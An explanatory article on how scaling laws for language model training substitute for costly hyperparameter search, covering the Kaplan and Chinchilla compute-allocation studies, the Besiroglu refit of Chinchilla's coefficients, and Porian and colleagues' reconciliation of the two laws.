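# Scaling laws as a substitute for hyperparameter search in large model training

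## Why the largest models cannot be tuned by trial and error

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to a set of small training runs and extrapolate to a large one. Developers of large language models mostly use scaling laws to decide how to divide a fixed computation budget between a bigger network and more text.

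Researchers usually tune a small network without a scaling law, by training it many times with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training starts) and keeping the best result. Hyperparameters include the network's size and shape, the length of training and several settings of the training algorithm. A very large model often costs too much to train even twice for comparison. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) credit scaling laws with "tremendous success at balancing data and compute without search", but note that scale is only one part of a model's design. The mix of training data, the regularisation (methods that keep a network from merely memorising its data) and the architecture (the network's internal layout) also affect the result, and a scaling law for size and data gives no values for them.

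### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position gives a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the model on a large body of text to make the actual next token more probable. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured on text it did not train on. A lower loss is better, and with natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token.

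Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that doubling a model's size, with ample data, multiplied its loss by only about 0.95. By that estimate, a badly chosen learning rate that raises the loss by 5 percent cancels the gain from doubling the model's size.

Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, the values inside the network that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions or multiplications. The relation between the three comes from counting arithmetic. In the forward pass, which turns text into predictions, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter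 should change, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second would need about 33 hours.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism through which a prediction draws on earlier tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the ratio of this missing part to the main computation is the length of text the model handles at once, divided by twelve times the network's width. With a text of 1,024 tokens, the ratio is 5 percent for a network 1,600 units wide and 133 percent for one 64 units wide. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) train networks that narrow in *Small-Scale Experiments*, so they count "effective parameters", a figure that includes the computation for attention and keeps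 the formula accurate.

### What the settings do

At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of text, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on that batch fastest) and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. If it is too low, the model has learned little by the time the run ends, and if it is too high, the loss fluctuates or diverges.

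The learning rate usually rises from near zero over a short warmup, because large early updates can wreck a network that starts from random values, and falls later (decay) so the parameters can settle. Kaplan and colleagues typically raised it over the first 3,000 of 250,000 steps, then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. A cosine schedule requires the developer to fix the run's length in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule instead holds the rate constant after warmup until a final decay, which took up the last fifth of training in Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments. One long run can then branch into finished models with eight different training lengths, which saves compute when varying D.

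Batch size is the amount of text the model processes in each training step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and is easier to split across many machines, but for a fixed number of training tokens it means fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues describe a critical batch size, roughly the best compromise between training time and compute, and put it at 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training for the largest models they could train.

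Most language models train with Adam or a close variant. Adam moves each parameter according to a running average of its recent gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how far back these averages reach, which is roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, or 10 steps at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999. Weight decay and dropout are both forms of regularisation. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's internal signals during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

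Depth is the number of layers, and width is the size of each layer. In a standard transformer, the architecture of nearly all these models, the number of parameters, N, is about 12 × depth × width², so 48 layers of width 1,600 give about 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that the balance of depth and width mattered little at a fixed N. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer one. Whether 3 percent is a small difference is debatable, since by their own fit, closing that gap takes about one and a half times as many parameters.

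A developer cannot safely tune these dials one at a time, because they interact. A larger batch usually calls for a higher learning rate, for example, and in common versions of Adam the pull of weight decay is proportional to the learning rate. Experienced developers can guess roughly where good values lie, but a search still has to range widely enough to include the best ones. These are the ranges over which Lourie and colleagues searched in 2026:

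| Hyperparameter | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Batch size (sequences of text) | 64 | 4,096 |
| Adam β₁ | 0.7 | 0.999 |
| Adam β₂ | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup, as a share of training steps | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Base of the rotary position encoding | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The last of these affects how the network represents the distance between tokens.

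### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive. After careful tuning, logistic regression, a far simpler method than a neural network, reached 91.56 percent accuracy, compared with 91.58 and 92.22 percent for two neural networks. But nobody can write down the loss as a function of the settings, so finding out how good a setting is requires training the model with it.

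Grid search takes a short list of values for each setting and trains the model once for every combination. It is simple, and all the runs can go in parallel. But the number of runs is the product of the lengths of the lists, so it grows exponentially with the number of settings. Seven settings with five values each require 5⁷ = 78,125 runs. Even that grid is coarse. Five learning rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale across the range in the table are all powers of ten, with none between 0.001 and 0.01.

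Random search draws the settings of each run independently from a fixed distribution and keeps the best result. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why it usually beats a grid of the same size. Only a few settings tend to matter much, and these differ between data sets. A grid spends most of its runs repeating the same few values of these important settings. If only one of two settings matters, a grid of nine runs tests three values of it, while random search tests nine. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), with 60 runs over six settings, a grid can test only about two values of each setting, while random search tests 60. Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with the results of experts who had combined manual tuning with grids over 32 settings. Random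 search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one.

The number of random draws needed depends on how rare good combinations of hyperparameters are. If a fraction p of the search space is good enough, k draws include at least one good combination with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Franceschi and colleagues take a case in which three hyperparameters matter and good values fill half the range of each. Then p is 1/8, and 23 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding a good combination, however many irrelevant hyperparameters there are. If seven mattered instead of three, p would be 1/128 and the same chance would require 382 draws. Random draws can also cover the space unevenly. With two hyperparameters, four draws miss at least one quadrant of the search space about nine times in ten.

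Bayesian optimisation uses the results of finished runs to choose the next one. It fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model, the surrogate, to the losses so far. The surrogate predicts the loss for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, which is high where the predicted loss is low (exploitation) or the uncertainty is large (exploration), and the next run uses the settings with the highest score. DeepMind used this method to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Bayesian optimisation typically needs far fewer runs than random search, but in its basic form each choice has to wait for the previous result. If a run lasts three weeks, thirty in sequence take 90 weeks. Launching several at once shortens the wait but means choosing each with less information.

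A developer can also save compute by stopping unpromising runs early. But early losses can be misleading, because a run whose learning rate has not yet decayed looks worse than it will at the end.

### The price at full size

Suppose that data grows in proportion to model size, so that D = rN for some fixed ratio r. Then C ≈ 6rN², and compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues give the resulting exchange rates in their 2026 paper. One run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. (The sizes are powers of two: 134 million is an eighth of the largest, and 8² is 64.)

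At those rates, the whole grid of 78,125 runs at 4 million parameters takes about as much compute as 1.2 runs at 1 billion. At 1 billion parameters, the grid takes as much compute as a single run of a model with 280 billion. In general, k trial runs at full size take as much compute as one run with √k times the parameters and √k times the data. Even the modest search of 23 draws takes enough compute to train a model nearly five times larger. A developer with that much compute would normally rather train the larger model, and experiments already take up more of the compute in model development than final training runs do.

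Small models are attractive test beds because they take little compute to train. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university laboratory can run hundreds of trials. But the best settings for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

### The loss surface

It helps to have a name for what a search explores. Write x for a full set of hyperparameter values and Y for the validation loss of a model trained with them, that is, its loss on text kept apart from training. Following Lourie and colleagues in their 2025 paper, the hyperparameter loss surface is the function

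g(x) = E[Y | x]

where E stands for the expected value: the average loss over many training runs with the same settings x. Its lowest point is what every search is after, and near that point the surface turns out to have a simple shape. The lowest loss that any choice of the other settings can reach at a given N and D is the tuned frontier. The distance between that frontier and the loss that a particular training recipe reaches is the tuning gap. A recipe here means the full set of hyperparameters, data and procedures for a run, with any rules for changing them as the model grows.

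The average is necessary because Y varies between runs with the same x. A number called the random seed determines a network's starting parameter values and the order in which it receives its training data. Lourie, He and Cho took eight settings of an image classifier, from good to bad, and retrained each 128 times. For the better settings the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, and for the worst it was larger. One run of each is therefore not enough to reliably rank two good settings whose true error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points. Picking the lowest of many results also favours lucky runs, so the setting that a search selects tends to look somewhat better than it is. In the 2026 experiments Lourie and colleagues held the seeds fixed, which removes some of this noise from comparisons but makes them depend on one ordering of the data.

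### Ways round the cost

Researchers have tried three ways to avoid a search at full size. One is to predict the loss from smaller training runs. They train small models of various sizes on various amounts of data, fit a formula for the loss in terms of model size N and amount of data D, and pick the compute-optimal allocation, the N and D with the lowest predicted loss for the available compute C. This method chooses only N and D and assumes the rest of the training recipe is already fixed.

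Another approach is to predict the best settings themselves. Researchers tune hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size at several small scales, then fit a hyperparameter scaling law, a formula for how the best value of each changes as N, D or C grows.

The remaining approach is to make the best settings independent of scale. The best-known version, μTransfer, does this by changing how a network's initial weights and learning rates depend on its width. When this works, a developer can tune a small model and use the same settings for the large one.

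## Training sweeps over model size and data

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Over wide ranges, a network's loss follows power laws in both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Researchers can therefore use small training runs to predict the loss of a much larger one.

### The first joint formulas

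Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls with more data in four fields: machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and at every size looked for the network with the lowest validation loss. The best losses fell along a curve of the form

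ε(m) = αm^β

where m is the amount of data and β is a negative exponent. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.0656. Doubling the data thus multiplied the loss by about 0.96, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 four times as much data would be enough.

The best network size also followed a power law. For word models, it grew roughly as the 0.69th power of the amount of data, so with ten times as much data, the best model had about five times as many parameters. These sizes are best for a given amount of data regardless of compute, so they don't show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data.

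Hestness and colleagues produced these curves by searching, so the curves did not replace a search. At each data size they tried networks of many sizes, and in most cases several batch sizes and learning rates. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. When the language models did worse than the power law on the larger subsets, the team treated the gap as a sign of poor tuning, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of it. Investigating such gaps is a sensible way to find bugs, but tuning harder wherever a point misses the line also makes the results appear to fit the power law better.

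In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid hyperparameter searches at large scale. They chose a rule for enlarging each network, usually by widening it, and held every other hyperparameter constant. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs, they trained all 49 combinations of seven network sizes and seven amounts of data. They did much the same for eight other image or text data sets.

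Two regularities suggested a formula. With a fixed amount of data, a larger network helps at first, but the error then levels off at a value that depends on the data. With a network of fixed size, more data helps until the error levels off at a value that depends on the network. The simplest function with both properties is a sum, which in the notation of language models is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

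E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. A, B, α and β are positive constants to fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues added a correction for cases where the network is so small, or the data so scarce, that predictions are no better than chance.

They then fitted the formula using only networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and used it to predict the error of all the larger combinations. The predictions for ImageNet were off by 4.5 percent on average. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they were off by 0.5 percent.

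Because the hyperparameters never changed, the formula describes the loss of one training recipe, which at some sizes may be well above the loss that tuning would achieve. Rosenfeld and colleagues called this restriction "both a blessing and a challenge". They guessed that good hyperparameters might follow their own scaling rules, and left that to later work.

### Mostly bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, with models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Their parameter count, N, excluded the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without it. When data was ample, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076. When the model was large and data was the limit, it was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the dataset size in tokens. Neither formula has a constant for irreducible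 loss. Both must therefore fail eventually, since natural text is not perfectly predictable.

To divide a compute budget C, they fitted the loss as a function of model size and the number of training steps, then looked for the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best model size N grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D as C^0.27. The exponents add up to 1 because C is proportional to N times D. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) summarises the advice as saying that with ten times more compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the data should increase 1.8 times. The published exponents give 5.4 and 1.9.

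Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. The exact size matters little, since they estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. But the effect of an error in the exponent relating the best model size to compute grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 lead to model sizes that differ by a factor of five.

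Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold. If data grows as slowly with compute as they recommended, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below the minimum set by the data law. They estimated that this happens at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs and 10¹² parameters, and warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters announced in 2021, took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, about two-thirds of their compute estimate.

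The sweep also depended on settings that the scaling law does not include. Kaplan and colleagues tuned learning rates and used a rule of thumb that lowers the rate as the model grows. The rule fails above about 12 billion parameters, where it gives a negative learning rate. They also warned that they might not have tuned some setting that has an important effect on the trends, such as momentum or the scale of the starting weights.

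Developers built larger models without using much more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Gopher used the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, used 270 billion.

### Three estimates from 400 models

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave different advice after training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. No run went through its data more than once, so the results do not cover repeated data.

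Hoffmann and colleagues also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. If a cosine schedule is more than 25 percent longer than the run, the learning rate is still too high at the end and the loss is noticeably worse. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, which Hoffmann and colleagues give as one reason the two studies disagree. Hoffmann and colleagues used their runs to estimate the best allocation of compute between model size and data in three ways.

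The training-curve envelope uses the loss throughout each run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size with four schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and plotted loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute (C), they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size (N) and the number of tokens it had seen (D). These points form the lower edge, or envelope, of the curves. Fitting power laws to them gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50. All the selected points came from the last 15 percent of a run, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling. A single long run is therefore a poor substitute for several shorter ones, at least with a cosine schedule.

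The IsoFLOP method compares only finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine amounts of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and for each one trained models of many sizes, with the number of tokens adjusted to use exactly that compute. A model that is too small cannot represent the patterns in the text, and one that is too large sees too few tokens, so loss plotted against model size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley,

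L = p₂(log N)² + p₁ log N + p₀

whose lowest point is at log N = −p₁/(2p₂). A power law through the nine lowest points gave an exponent of 0.49 for N. Researchers still use both methods: *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) applies them to models that train on several kinds of data.

For the parametric fit, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all these runs. This is the sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed, without the correction for guessing. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of a perfect predictor, A/N^α as the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β as the loss added by finite training. To find the five constants, they minimised the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size,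 so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. Because such a fit can get stuck in a poor solution, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. The fit implied that the optimal N grows as compute to the power 0.46.

| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best model for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-curve envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters |
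| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | Just over 60 billion |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

By all three estimates, Gopher was several times too large for its compute budget. The estimates share a training recipe and many of the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on a collection of web pages and on computer code, and found exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for N.

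### The test against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. They had estimated that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose the top of that range partly because of the amount of text available and partly for computational efficiency.

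Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every evaluation. Its loss was lower on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It scored higher in 51 of the subjects and lower in four. On 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for Gopher. Because Chinchilla is smaller, it also takes less compute to run after training.

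Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and amount of data, however. Its peak learning rate was 2.5 times Gopher's, and its batches were half as large. Its developers replaced Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, and found that this change alone lowered the loss. They also altered the tokeniser and slightly changed the mix of data. The comparison shows that the new training setup as a whole was better at equal compute, but it does not isolate the gain from the new allocation of compute between model size and data.

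For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters, while the training-curve envelope gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss, although the shared learning rate could suit one size better than the other.

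### Deriving the best split

The parametric form gives the allocation directly. A fixed amount of compute fixes the product of N and D, so choosing N also settles D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger model makes the term with A smaller and the term with B larger. To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiply through by N. The result is

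αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is how fast the loss falls for each proportional increase in N, and the right side is the same for D. At the best split, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1 percent more data. Rosenfeld and colleagues had derived an equivalent condition in 2019 by minimising computation at a given error.

Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

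N_opt = G(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β)

D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^b, with b = α/(α + β)

G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α + β))

The irreducible loss E has dropped out, so it does not affect the allocation. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. If β is smaller than α, the data term falls more slowly as D grows, so a larger share of each increase in compute should go to data.

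The formula also explains why an IsoFLOP curve has a single lowest point. As log N increases, one term falls exponentially and the other rises exponentially. The IsoFLOP method fits a parabola to this curve, but a parabola is always symmetrical, and the curve is symmetrical only if α and β are equal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of systematic error, along with sweeps that are not centred on the best model size.

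### A worked allocation

Take Gopher's compute, C = 5.76 × 10²³, so that C/6 = 9.6 × 10²². The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Then:

- a = 0.28/0.62 = 0.452
- G = (138.2/115.0)^(1/0.62) = 1.34
- N_opt = 1.34 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.452 ≈ 32 billion parameters
- D_opt = 9.6 × 10²²/(32 billion) ≈ 3.0 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues' plot of their fitted law puts the best model at 40 billion parameters, but they trained one with 70 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) explains the disagreement. They recovered the data from a published scatter plot by reading the position and colour of each dot in the image file, which gave each loss to within about 0.01. They then excluded five runs that used extremely little data for their model size and refitted the law to the other 240. The refitted coefficients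 are A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172.

| Coefficients | a | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.452 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.456 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.513 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding explains the difference between 32 and 40 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file, where β is 0.2849 instead of 0.28. The correction adds only 0.005 to the exponent a, but C/6 is so large that this raises the result by about 30 percent. A slightly smaller G offsets part of the increase. With the more precise values, the formula reproduces the 40 billion in the original plot.

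The remaining difference, between 40 and 72 billion, comes from a mistake in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber loss over their runs instead of summing it. With over 400 runs, this made the loss, and its changes from one step of the fitting program to the next, hundreds of times smaller. The program stops when these changes become very small, so it stopped before reaching the best coefficients. Hoffmann's team confirmed this explanation.

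One clue was the narrow interval that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had found it by refitting the law to random subsets of their data, but each refit also stopped early, close to where it started, so the estimates of a barely varied. Besiroglu and colleagues' own standard error for a is about 0.02.

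The refit makes the parametric method agree with the other two and with Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio became a common rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) refitted the law using three sets of parameter counts for the models, which differed by up to 15.2 percent, and still found a best ratio of about 20.

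The faulty coefficients would have done less harm than the gap between 32 and 72 billion parameters suggests. The refitted law predicts that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's compute would reach a loss of 1.981, compared with 1.974 for the best split between model size and data, so it would waste about a fifth of the compute. For Gopher's own allocation, the law predicts a loss of 2.00, which a run with the same recipe and a good split could match with about half the compute.

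Larger extrapolations are less certain. For 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, a threefold range in model size. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for coefficients that fitted at least as well as those from a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute required to reach the same loss. A better fitting algorithm can remove part of this spread, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

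### The search that the law removes

For a given amount of compute C, the parameter count N and token count D must satisfy 6ND = C, so choosing N also determines D, and a larger model trains on fewer tokens. A direct search would train several full-size models with different values of N and keep the best, but the scaling law makes those runs unnecessary.

Fitting a scaling law takes far less compute than running trials at full size. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest IsoFLOP runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs each, 1/192 of the compute used to train Gopher. If their nine amounts of compute were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with ten model sizes at each, all 90 runs together would take about a tenth of Gopher's compute. Ten full-size trial runs would take ten times Gopher's compute. The fitted law also gives the split between model size and data for any other amount of compute, as long as the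 extrapolation holds.

The developer still has to train the small models, and each needs a complete recipe. Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the work into four stages: designing the recipe, training the models, measuring their losses and fitting the curve. The design stage includes choosing an architecture, hyperparameters and a data mix for every size in the sweep. Hoffmann and colleagues write that they "rely on existing work and provided experimental heuristics" for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size, the optimiser and the width-to-depth ratio. In the envelope runs, for example, the peak learning rate fell from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. They used 1 × 10⁻⁴ for Chinchilla, which is several times larger than the largest of those models.

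Hyperparameters have to be tuned before the sweep when there is no established experience to draw on. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the IsoFLOP method to agents that learn by trial and error. Its experiments took each model's hyperparameters from separate scaling laws and repeated every model size with several random seeds because results varied between runs.

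It is also prudent to train at least one model between the sweep and the final run. Hoffmann and colleagues did not run such a test, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly than a power law at high compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The sweep stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and one further model used ten times as much compute. The law predicted a loss of 2.74 for that model, and the measured loss was 2.76. The model used the same learning-rate rule as the sweep, so the test could not have exposed a rule that was equally poor at every size.

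## Reproductions and refits of the published laws

Kaplan and colleagues' method had several flaws that mainly affected small models. Each looked minor, but together they explain why Kaplan and colleagues gave model size a larger share of additional compute than Hoffmann and colleagues did. A flaw that raises every model's loss by the same amount would not change the best split between model size and data, but these flaws did because they biased every comparison between small and large models.

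### Correcting Kaplan's recipe step by step

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' law and then removed the suspected causes of the discrepancy one after another. They analysed over 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. For each of 12 compute budgets, they estimated the best model size from an IsoFLOP curve, then fitted a power law to the estimates.

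Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 but recommended 0.73. They suspected that their batches were too large for the smaller runs, so they lowered the exponent by estimating how much compute smaller batches would have needed. Porian and colleagues started from the method without this correction.

| Method | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
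|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Learning rate, batch size and β₂ tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The last column gives the range of the best ratio over the 12 amounts of compute. With the tuned recipe it is nearly constant.

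The first correction is to count a language model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of both model size and compute. This layer turns the network's internal signals into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the network's width times the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so it makes up most of a very small model and little of a large one. In Porian and colleagues' models, leaving it out misses about 10 percent of the compute at the large end and about 90 percent at the small end. Small models therefore appeared to use less compute than they did, which made them look better than larger models at low compute budgets when the larger models were the better choice. This error shrank as compute grew, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it did.

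Warmup also distorted the small runs. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model size. At low compute, the best run would normally have ended before the warmup did, so getting past the warmup required a smaller model and more tokens than would have been best. Once compute was large enough to remove this constraint, the best number of tokens grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly, which again inflated the exponent. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, which made the warmup about 300 times shorter for their smallest model.

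Porian and colleagues next tested learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues' cosine schedule was 131 billion tokens long, but none of the best runs at these scales used more than 10 billion, so the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5 percent when they ended. Porian and colleagues matched the cosine schedule to the length of each run, and the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571.

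Tuning the batch size, learning rate and Adam's β₂ closed the rest of the gap. With Kaplan and colleagues' batches of about half a million tokens, a 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gets fewer than 200 steps. Porian and colleagues searched over batch sizes and learning rates for models of 5 to 108 million parameters, and used the results to set both for every size. At first they kept β₂ at 0.95, which averages squared gradients over about 20 steps, too few for the noisy gradients of small batches. Adding 0.99 and 0.999 to the search fixed this. For Chinchilla's compute, the resulting law predicts a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

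This final recipe keeps the learning rate constant after warmup. If missing decay had caused the disagreement, the recipe should have given an exponent well above 0.5, but it did not. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best allocation. In Porian and colleagues' runs, decay still lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute.

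The contribution of each correction could depend on the order in which Porian and colleagues made them, but tuning had about the same effect whether it was applied before or after the other two. Tuning after the corrections to counting and warmup lowered the exponent by 0.105. When they kept the tuned settings and undid those two corrections, the exponent was 0.717, which is 0.118 below the original 0.835. This is also close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues got by adjusting their exponent of 0.88 for batch size, so their adjustment was about right.

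The grid's largest compute budget was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and Chinchilla used roughly 23,000 times as much. If two laws with exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 agree at the top of the grid, their best model sizes differ by a factor of 30 at Chinchilla's compute. Even the gap between 0.602 and 0.497, which comes from tuning alone, changes the best model size there by a factor of nearly three.

### How tuning bends the curve

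At the lowest amounts of compute, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5, which is a very large difference for a language model. At the highest, neither made much difference. Because the gap between tuned and untuned runs shrank as models grew, a law fitted to untuned runs includes that shrinkage in its estimate of the effect of scale.

In the reproduction, two errors in Kaplan and colleagues' method nearly cancelled. Their training recipe made the loss too high at a given amount of compute, and leaving the last layer out of the compute count made the compute look too low. Their curve of best loss against compute therefore almost coincided with the curve from the tuned recipe, so a developer could have predicted the loss well from a law that allocated compute poorly between model size and data.

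A power law with a constant for irreducible loss fitted the best losses well when the settings were tuned, but it extrapolated poorly with the other recipes. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good hyperparameters. They tested the tuned trend by training their largest model with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about three times the largest compute budget in the grid, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend.

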